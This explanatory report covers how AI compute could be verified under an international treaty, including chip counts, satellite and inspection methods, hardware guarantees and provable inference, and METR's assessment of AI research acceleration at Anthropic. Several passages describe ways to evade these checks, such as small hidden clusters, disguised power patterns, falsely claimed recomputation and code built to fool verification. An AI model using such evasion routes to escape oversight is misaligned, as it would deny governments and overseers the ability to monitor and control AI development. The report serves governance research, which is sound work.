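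An H100-equivalent is the common unit for comparing chips. Epoch takes a chip's maximum rate of 8-bit arithmetic and divides it by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Huawei's disclosures put the 910C at 0.76, so

105,000 × 0.76 = 79,800

and the older chips bring the total to about 81,000. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

The figure for Colossus 2 is much firmer. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX disclosed its chip numbers in a securities filing: two clusters of about 110,000 Nvidia chips each, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, 440,000 chips come to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger's estimated capacity is 7.3% of that, or 3% to 13% across the interval, so Colossus 2 is much larger despite the fourfold uncertainty about Horinger. That uncertainty would matter under a treaty that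 capped each site at 100,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch could not say with confidence whether Horinger complied.

Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Even that is only 11% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Images can also show that a declaration is exaggerated. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported in January 2026 that the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling.

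### Why chips are easier to count than models

Large computing facilities are easier to detect than models, which a thief can carry on a few disks and copy for almost nothing. A hundred thousand chips need a substation, rows of diesel generators and a few years of construction, all visible from orbit.

Very few companies can make advanced chips, so analysts can also count chips by tracking those companies' output. Nvidia has to report its sales to shareholders. Huawei discloses less, but its output depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged next to the processor, which is scarce in China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's whole domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be only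 about 11% of Nvidia's.

Counts from factories and counts from satellites miss different things, so it is worth comparing them. Judging by chip sales, Epoch's catalogue of data centres contained about 46% (interval 30% to 79%) of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, so more than half of the world's AI chips are probably in buildings it doesn't include. Most of those buildings aren't secret, since Epoch began with large American sites and is still adding others. But an inspector who found the same shortfall in one country's declaration would have to explain it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accordingly recommends satellite images as one method among several for monitoring AI agreements.

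### Smuggled, stored and scattered chips

Smuggled chips are missing from the official sales records for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The lower figure is close to what indictments and investigative reporting already document. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

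Chips in a warehouse give off no heat, so satellites can't find a stockpile. Before Huawei relied on Chinese factories, it obtained about 3 million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a proxy, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Together they had the computing power of about a million H100s. A count of only finished data centres at the time would have missed them.

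Small sites are a harder problem. Epoch says it can easily miss data centres below 100 megawatts. A training run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, needs the equivalent of about 2,500 H100s for four months. That is about 3,300 Ascend 910Cs, which would use 5 megawatts at 1,500 watts each. A run ten times as large would use 50 megawatts. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Satellites are good at finding the giant campuses a country needs to serve millions of users, but they can't rule out a single forbidden training run.

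The remaining uncertainty is how well the domestic chips perform. The 910C's 0.76 rating is based on peak speed on paper and leaves out memory and software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. If Huawei's chips sustained 25% of their peak speed in training while H100s sustained 40%, Horinger would perform like 51,000 H100s instead of 81,000. Better software could recover the difference without visibly changing the buildings. Huawei knows how its chips actually perform, but an outside estimate that gets this wrong will be off in the same direction at every Huawei site, as with an error in the constant for Soviet rock.

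### Rented computing, and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can also rent American chips in Malaysia, which a survey of Inner Mongolia would miss. In the United States too, who owns chips is a poor guide to who uses them. SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic is among the companies that use them.

Outsiders know less about renting than about any other source of Chinese computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents were sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of them were available to rent. Cloud providers don't publish how much of this goes to Chinese customers, if they track it at all. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, and about a third of the supply suitable for training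 the most advanced models. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated the overall share at more than a third.

On November 16, the US Commerce Department issued a rule, effective three days later, to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres outside the US. Anyone supplying advanced chips to such a data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Existing providers have ninety days to get one. The department treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. The rule does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in US data centres, though ChinaTalk expects the department to clarify this.

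If the department enforces the rule, the US government should also learn from the applications who is renting what, which would fill the largest gap in the count. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the department will enforce it. The rule could also push some customers towards smuggled chips, which are harder to trace than a rental contract.

### What the totals come to

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity to get roughly 2.7 million H100-equivalents. In a second article with the same title, ChinaTalk estimated the total from demand, without seeing the first figure. It estimated that running China's AI services takes 237,000 H100-equivalents working around the clock, or 431,000 if chips in service are busy 55% of the time. Training adds another 128,000, for a total of about 559,000. ChinaTalk then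 assumed that only 20% of all the country's chips are at work at any moment, which gives 2.8 million.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the total depends heavily on that last assumption. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% possible, which would put the total at 5.6 million at the low end and 1.9 million at the high end.

By October the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated the figure at 4.6 million, including about a million rented. It projects 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Some of the increase since April is real growth, and some probably comes from differences in how the estimates were made.

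China's own official total was 788 × 10^18 16-bit operations per second in June 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). An H100 performs about 10^15, so the total equals just under 800,000 H100s. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies the equivalent of about 2 million at the end of that year. Six months of building would explain part of the difference, and undeclared smuggled chips might explain more. Inspectors would question the official figure closely if China declared it under a treaty.

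Tao also cites an Epoch estimate that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. Applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, those shares give roughly 14 million and 3 million. Other comparisons produce much larger ratios:

| What is compared | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI computing power, 2025 | about 5 times | Epoch AI, cited by Tao |
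| High-performance clusters, 2025 | up to 10 times | RAND, cited by Tao |
| Computing power for training, 2026 | about 16 times | Institute for Progress, cited by ServerNews |
| Chips made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 times | Institute for Progress |

The range in the last row depends on whether one rates Nvidia's newest chips by their 8-bit or 4-bit speed. Two governments would have to agree on what to count before they argued about compliance, and each would know which definition favoured it.

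People also quote the ratios loosely. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* applies the sixteenfold advantage to all AI computing power. Sixteen times 4.6 million would be 74 million H100-equivalents, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The advantage is more likely to be in computing power for training.

### A sixteenfold gap and a six-month lag

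The best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch comparison of GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 that found a gap of six to seven months. Both figures compare released models, and American companies have stronger ones in-house. Chinese models may also be further behind in particular fields. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions a joint American and British assessment that found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, well below the best American models at hacking.

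Six months still seems short for a country with a sixteenth of the training compute. Part of the reason is that a single model needs only a small part of a country's capacity. Horinger's chips have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, and if Huawei could use all of them for one job, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 18 days. Colossus 2 would need about 32 hours. Anthropic said in Kaplan's December disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations.

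The extra capacity is more useful for the work surrounding the final training run than for the run itself. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. A developer with that much hardware can try many ideas at once, keep the best, and serve more customers. A chip count sets an upper limit on all this activity, but that limit is far above what one dangerous model requires, and the count doesn't measure how good the ideas are.

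Algorithmic progress also makes a large gap in compute worth surprisingly little time. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, while China's own supply grows 1.9-fold. Together these improve what China can train by a factor of about 11 each year, and

log(16) ÷ log(11.4) = 1.14 years

so China would match today's American models in about 14 months. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress got a similar answer, 13 months, from its analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This accounts for a lag of about a year, so something else has to explain why the measured one is half as long.

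The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of the expected 13-month lag by distilling American models. China has rejected American accusations of such distillation, and the estimate depends on the 13-month figure being right. If algorithmic progress is slower, as some estimates in the literature suggest, the expected lag would be longer and distillation would have to make up more of the difference.

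A different explanation is that the leading Chinese developers have more computing power than the national ratio suggests because they rent or smuggle chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them. If a few companies get most of the good chips, the national average is the wrong number to compare.

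The Americans acted on both explanations at once. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and the rental rule followed in November. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, the developer of GLM, has postponed releases for lack of chips and that the lag could grow to nine months. If it does, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible, and therefore which explanation matters more. DeepSeek is meanwhile adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which would help it make better use of sites like Horinger.

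American politicians tend to treat any sign of Chinese progress as a reason not to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that they often mistake resources for useful capabilities, and found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough. A better chip count would not settle that question, and it might attribute some of the computation to the wrong country. When a Chinese developer distils an American model, it benefits from computation done on chips in Tennessee, but a national inventory would record those chips as part of the American advantage.

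## Proposals to verify how chips are used

Counting a country's chips gives an upper limit on how much it can compute, but doesn't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Two designs for an international agreement are meant to make it possible to tell.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors find the chips, confirm that nobody is using them for a training run above an agreed size, and confirm that tests of a model are genuine. Baker and colleagues want to verify compliance with a wider range of rules, covering the models, data and code in any work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Their design has six layers: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblowers,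 interviews and national intelligence. Each complete layer should be able to detect a violation on its own. Within a layer, though, a violator only has to defeat the weakest check. For example, if inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a violator would do better to build a hidden data centre than to make a false declaration.

Scher and Thiergart would rather restrict dangerous development directly than limit training compute, but nobody can yet define such development well enough for an inspector to apply the definition. They settle for limiting the size of the pretraining run because it roughly indicates danger, existing laws already use it, and it can be checked in clear steps. They expect this proxy to get worse as more of the danger comes from later training and from the use of finished models.

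### Registering the chips and keeping them in place

Each government would first declare its data centres and list the chips in them. Inspectors would visit, check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips, install cameras and watch the exits. New chips would join the list at the factory, and everyone who later handled them would document the transfer.

Cameras pointed at racks of chips can show that the declared chips are still where they should be. They reveal little beyond the chips' number and location, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The main weakness is that cameras can't show what the chips are computing.

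Chips could also report their location. A server sends a signal, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from at most 300 kilometres away. But anyone who extracts the key can make a different device answer in the chip's place.

### Re-running part of a training run

During training, a developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint. Under this proposal, the developer would also record the data, settings and random numbers that led from each checkpoint to the next. Inspectors would pick some stretches of training between checkpoints at random, load the starting checkpoint of each in a separate data centre that both governments trust, repeat the training steps and check whether they reach the next checkpoint.

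Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, and the developer was really using the chips for something else during 50 of them. If inspectors pick 60 segments at random and repeat them, each pick has a 95% chance of being genuine, so the chance of missing every false segment is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Inspectors would catch the developer about 95% of the time while repeating only 6% of the work. With 10 false segments, their chance of catching the developer would fall to about 45%.

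A match is good evidence that the declared work took place. Inspectors could then add up the work they have confirmed and compare it with what the site could have done, a method called compute accounting. Ten thousand chips at 40% utilisation can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If inspectors confirm 2.5 × 10^25 of these, 6 × 10^24 remain unexplained. That is too few for a run of 10^25 operations, although two sites with the same gap could complete one together.

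This accounting also has a loophole. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations may perform 1.5 × 10^25. A developer could claim to have repeated operations when it hadn't, and use the spare 5 × 10^24 for secret work.

Re-running exposes the parameters, data and code, which a developer most wants to hide, so the trusted data centre would report only whether the segments matched. Scher and Thiergart think it would be very hard to build a data centre that both governments trusted. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool the check is still an unsolved problem.

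*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check a data centre operator's records. A device would capture all traffic entering and leaving the data centre and store a time-stamped cryptographic fingerprint of it. If inspectors later asked about a particular hour, the operator would have to produce declared work that matched the stored fingerprints. A match wouldn't show that the work was permitted, so inspectors would have to establish that separately.

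### Telling training from inference

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on network traffic among the most promising methods that don't require access to code. A developer training a large model usually splits each batch of text among many groups of chips. The groups then have to combine the adjustments they calculate, one number for every parameter. Groups that serve customers only need to send and receive text. Engineers could therefore divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything else.

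When training a model with 100 billion parameters, a pod would have to send 200 gigabytes in each exchange, at two bytes per adjustment. Under a limit of one megabyte a second, each exchange would take 2.3 days, so a 90-day training run would have time for 39 exchanges instead of the many thousands it would normally need. The pod could still serve customers normally under that limit, because generating 100,000 tokens a second requires sending out less than a megabyte a second.

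Inspectors would need to see the cables and switches but none of the code, so developers would reveal very little. The method's main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication between groups. The limit would also hinder legitimate services that send images or video. It is a poor check on RL too, because much of RL's computation is inference, used to generate attempts at tasks.

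Power use also tends to differ between training and inference. Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise the difference by making its training perhaps 20% less efficient, a loss it could easily tolerate. An inspector could make this harder by reading the code once, recording the power pattern of the approved work, and checking later readings against it. The inspector would have to read the code again after every major change.

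### Devices inside or beside the chips

Chips could also record their own activity. With a feature called secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software carries an approved signature, and that software could log what the chip does. No other method gives as complete a view of how a chip is used. But inspectors would have to trust that the manufacturer hadn't built in a secret way around the log, which would be hard for an American inspecting Huawei chips or a Chinese inspector checking Nvidia chips.

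A quicker option is to put a second, simpler processor beside each AI chip and enclose both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The general approach is called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The second processor could count operations, compare samples of the chip's memory with the declared work, or encrypt the chip's connections so that it can communicate only with approved partners. Engineers could fit such devices to existing chips. Because the device would have access to everything, anyone who compromised it could obtain the developer's secrets.

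Some versions could also stop a chip from working unless an international body renewed its licence. Whoever controlled this mechanism could abuse it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve disabling a chip.

### Confirming which model is in use

Inspectors who test a model need to know that customers, or the army, are using the same one. A protected area of the chip can compute a fingerprint of the model's parameters and code during the test, and inspectors can compare it with a fingerprint from the system in use. The protected area can also hide the inspectors' questions from the developer and the parameters from the inspectors. The UK AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could hack the current versions.

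A newer method relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that Anthropic built with several partners. The provider publishes a commitment, a 6.5-megabyte file that ties the provider to one set of parameters without revealing them. It can then prove that this exact model produced a given reply. Anthropic's team tested the prototype on a Llama model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

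Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing it, or 94 times under the heaviest load the team tested. Proving every reply would take far too much chip time, but proving a random one in a thousand would add only about 7% to a provider's total. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes the company as suggesting that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. However, the proofs wouldn't reveal a better model that the developer kept for its own staff.

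### Asking the people involved

Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal things no instrument would detect, such as a second project in another city or an order to make a model fail its tests. Governments would offer whistleblowers protected reporting channels and asylum. Inspectors would interview researchers on neutral ground and ask only about compliance, though a researcher might still accidentally reveal a training method.

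Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing, few enough for inspectors to check where many of them work. The main weakness is that a small, loyal team may never tell anyone about its work.

### What is ready

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop:

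| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on network traffic | High | Under 1 year |
| Power patterns, with occasional code access | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location | High | 2–4 years |
| Confirming which model is in use | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Re-running samples of training | Medium | 1–5 years |
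| FlexHEG devices | Medium | 2–5 years |

Baker and colleagues also think the methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. They think states could get around the chip features and attached devices until engineers solve many open problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) similarly classes physical inspection and power monitoring as usable now, but describes the tools that a treaty most needs, including operation counters built into chips and proofs of training, as still at the research stage.

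Scher and Thiergart observe that access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector who may read all the code doesn't need a special chip to classify it. But governments would be most reluctant to show their code. Rivals could have fairly thorough verification soon if they accepted intrusive inspections, while more discreet verification would take several years of research.

### What a regulator can check from records

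The European Commission's task is simpler because it can demand documents from the companies it regulates. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, treats declared and undeclared training runs separately.

A regulator could check a declared training run by comparing three estimates of its compute, based on the model's design and training data, the chip-hours, and the electricity used. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but the study gives a gap of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible difference. A developer could still pass the check by understating its training data, chip-hours and electricity by the same factor.

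Cloud companies' billing records would provide a more independent check. They show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how fast the connections were, which gives an upper limit on the size of the training run. The check is weaker if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group, and a developer could evade it by splitting the work among several providers. The Commission would also need help from other governments, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

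To find undeclared training runs, the study suggests that cloud companies identify their large customers, as banks must, and that regulators keep a map of large clusters. Regulators could also estimate from a model's test scores how much compute it needed. This could flag a model that performs too well for its declared training, but it couldn't distinguish a dishonest developer from an unusually efficient one.

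Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, roughly thirty times as many as a training run at the European threshold needs.

### How few chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, that comes to 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so

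10^25 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 3,200 chips

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for the same capability to one-sixth each year. At that rate, the developer would need about 540 chips a year later. The table assumes one kilowatt per chip.

| Years of progress | Operations for the same capability | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3,200 | 3.2 MW |
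| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 540 | 0.5 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 90 | 0.09 MW |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. This conclusion rests on a single test of an image classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A site just large enough for a training run at the European threshold is therefore too small to find reliably by satellite, and two years later a container of chips might be enough to train an equally capable model.

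Traffic limits would fail too, because 90 chips fit inside one of the 128-chip pods, where connections are unrestricted.

This makes it hard to set a compute limit that holds capability fixed. If the treaty keeps the limit at 10^25 FLOP, a year later it permits a model that would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP when the parties signed. If the parties cut the limit to a sixth, inspectors have to find sites a sixth of the size, which means searching many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

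Slower algorithmic progress would give inspectors more time. If algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues' earlier study found for pretraining loss, the site would shrink to 540 chips after 21 months instead of 12 months. But someone evading the rules could also halve the number of chips by training for twice as long.

### Lower limits, fewer chips or less research

One answer is to start with a very low limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set ceilings on training compute, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and several others, sets the lowest ceiling, 10^24, and would also monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the cluster limit leaves considerable room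 for better training methods. Monitoring clusters this small would also bring inspectors into many universities and small companies.

Another proposal is to control the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to keep working as the threshold falls. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced processors. Governments could cap production or move every AI chip into a few monitored sites.

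The weak point of these proposals is the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of some 20 million can't readily be traced to an owner. Those chips would be enough for about 300 simultaneous runs of 10^25 operations each. A cap on chips also wouldn't stop algorithmic progress, though developers would probably improve their methods more slowly with fewer chips for experiments.

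Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to study the newest models and use them to strengthen defences before similar models spread. If this work took longer than expected, governments could restrict chip production and perhaps computationally expensive experiments on training methods.

Restricting research would address the cause of the shrinking clusters, but it is the hardest of these measures to verify. Many experiments are too small for Baker and colleagues' design to cover, so inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough about it to inform inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten leave research bans to future work.

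### Objections about RL, secrecy and cost

Both designs predate most of the growth in reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart present the limit on pretraining mainly as an example, and accept that a future agreement may have to cover later training and inference. The Joint Research Centre study treats customers' use of a finished model as outside the scope of a threshold for developers.

Baker and colleagues' proposal is better because inspectors would account for all large workloads, without having to decide beforehand which kinds were dangerous. But inspectors could still miss a small team of hackers running a finished model on a handful of chips. Baker and colleagues think chip features or traffic recorders might address this by keeping the model's parameters encrypted everywhere except on monitored chips.

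The objection about secrecy also came up in nuclear arms control. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. The article argues that the same problem will keep coming up with AI, because each additional check may expose something valuable, while protecting secrets leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more checks.

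The designers reply by proposing equipment that outputs only a verdict, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". This is a good answer in principle, but a state would have to trust equipment that doesn't exist yet. War on the Rocks considers a more modest agreement, in which both countries would declare large training runs in advance but not cap them. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared runs.

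Critics of Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, say that tracking chips would require a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that registration and inspection of factories, buyers and data centres would resemble existing American rules for addictive medicines. The author guesses that this might raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. The comparison with medicines is convincing for companies with 100,000 chips, but becomes less so as the threshold for regulation falls towards a university with two servers.

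### Where things stood at the end of 2026

Most activity in 2026 was research. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026) discusses ways for the two countries to check each other's claims, and concludes that finding arrangements both would accept needs more research, testing and contact with the authorities. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends that the US government speed up work on verification technology so that agreements between parties that distrust each other become possible.

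The American government's own measures are domestic. Six American companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors, who will examine the safety of models rather than how the companies use their chips (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord behind this deadline isn't legally binding (Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*).

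*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's survey from December 1, concludes that the technical tools are not yet ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Once ready, the new tools would allow the data centres to switch back on.

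## METR inside Anthropic: measuring progress with a developer's own data

Inspectors who can read a developer's records need much less special equipment. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff of METR, the organisation behind the time horizons, studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anyone who had looked only at the models on sale, or at the computation used to train them, would have missed much of that change.

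### What METR saw, and on what terms

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would stop further acceleration. According to METR's summary, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it could see scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and RL, training compute broken down by purpose, spending on AI agents, code output, staff surveys, and records of which employees were behind which advances. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

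Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR believes they know as much as anyone at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help made it possible to finish the study in 11 weeks, but it also meant METR worked largely from figures the company had prepared. An inspector enforcing a treaty would want to choose the records and rerun the tests.

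In exchange for the access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and state whether they depended on redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Three models that nobody outside had used

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote a plainer version, that the company had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised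 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relied on unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic finished training one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The company's technical report on Haiku 5.5, a small public model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it added data from newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi points out that with only the public models, one could still argue that there had been a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That argument is untenable once the internal models are included.

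Anthropic has estimated its earlier trend at about 13.6 index points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, its models would gain about 26 points a year, with an interval of about 20 to 38. If a treaty allowed 25 points a year, this evidence would not be enough to determine whether Anthropic had broken it, even though METR had far more access than any arms inspector could expect.

In December, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 6.9 index points higher than Fable 5.2, its best released model. That gap equals about six months of progress at the old rate, or a little over three at the new one.

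Adding unreleased models can also distort a trend line if the models are not all dated the same way. Suppose a model scoring 170 finishes training in January and is released in April, and an unreleased model scoring 180 finishes training in July. The developer gained 10 points in the six months between the ends of the two training runs, or 20 a year. An analyst who dated the older model by its release would get 10 points in three months, or 40 a year. A treaty would need one rule for dating models and a record of when each training run ended, which only the developer has.

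Anthropic's own public reporting had also lagged. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast as without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate. The report covered events only up to July 15, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. It did disclose that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. METR read both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

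### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

Developers had been increasing training compute for years, so the old trend already includes the effect of steady growth. Compute could explain faster progress only if it had begun to grow faster. METR saw the figures and was confident that this was not the cause. An inspector tracking Anthropic's training compute would therefore have seen nothing to explain the change.

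METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research, though it stressed that this was very uncertain. The company was moving at 1.9 times its old pace. If AI contributed 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

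By the same arithmetic, AI was making the research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1.9 ÷ 1.2). The true factor is somewhat higher, since AI was already helping a little before October 2025. This is lower than 1.9 because it compares the company's pace with what it would be without AI, rather than with its past pace. Anthropic's August statement was about the comparison with no AI, and a company can double its pace in a year without AI accounting for all of the increase. A treaty that limited acceleration would have to specify which comparison it uses. Inspectors can measure a company against its own past, but nobody can observe the same company working without AI.

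The distinction already matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety rules, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy and thought the company had already crossed it. The threshold's wording is open to interpretation, and for now Anthropic decides how to apply it.

The other evidence for AI's role came largely from the people using it. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees with the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey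 in May for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. If staff really were 12 times as productive while the company moved only twice as fast, something must have been limiting the company's progress, perhaps the wait for experiments to finish. People are probably also bad at estimating their own productivity gains.

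METR had not expected to find much acceleration. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report's opening, explains why: each further gain is harder to find, and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to increase remarkably to compensate. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project accepted an acceleration figure of about two, though some disagreement remained.

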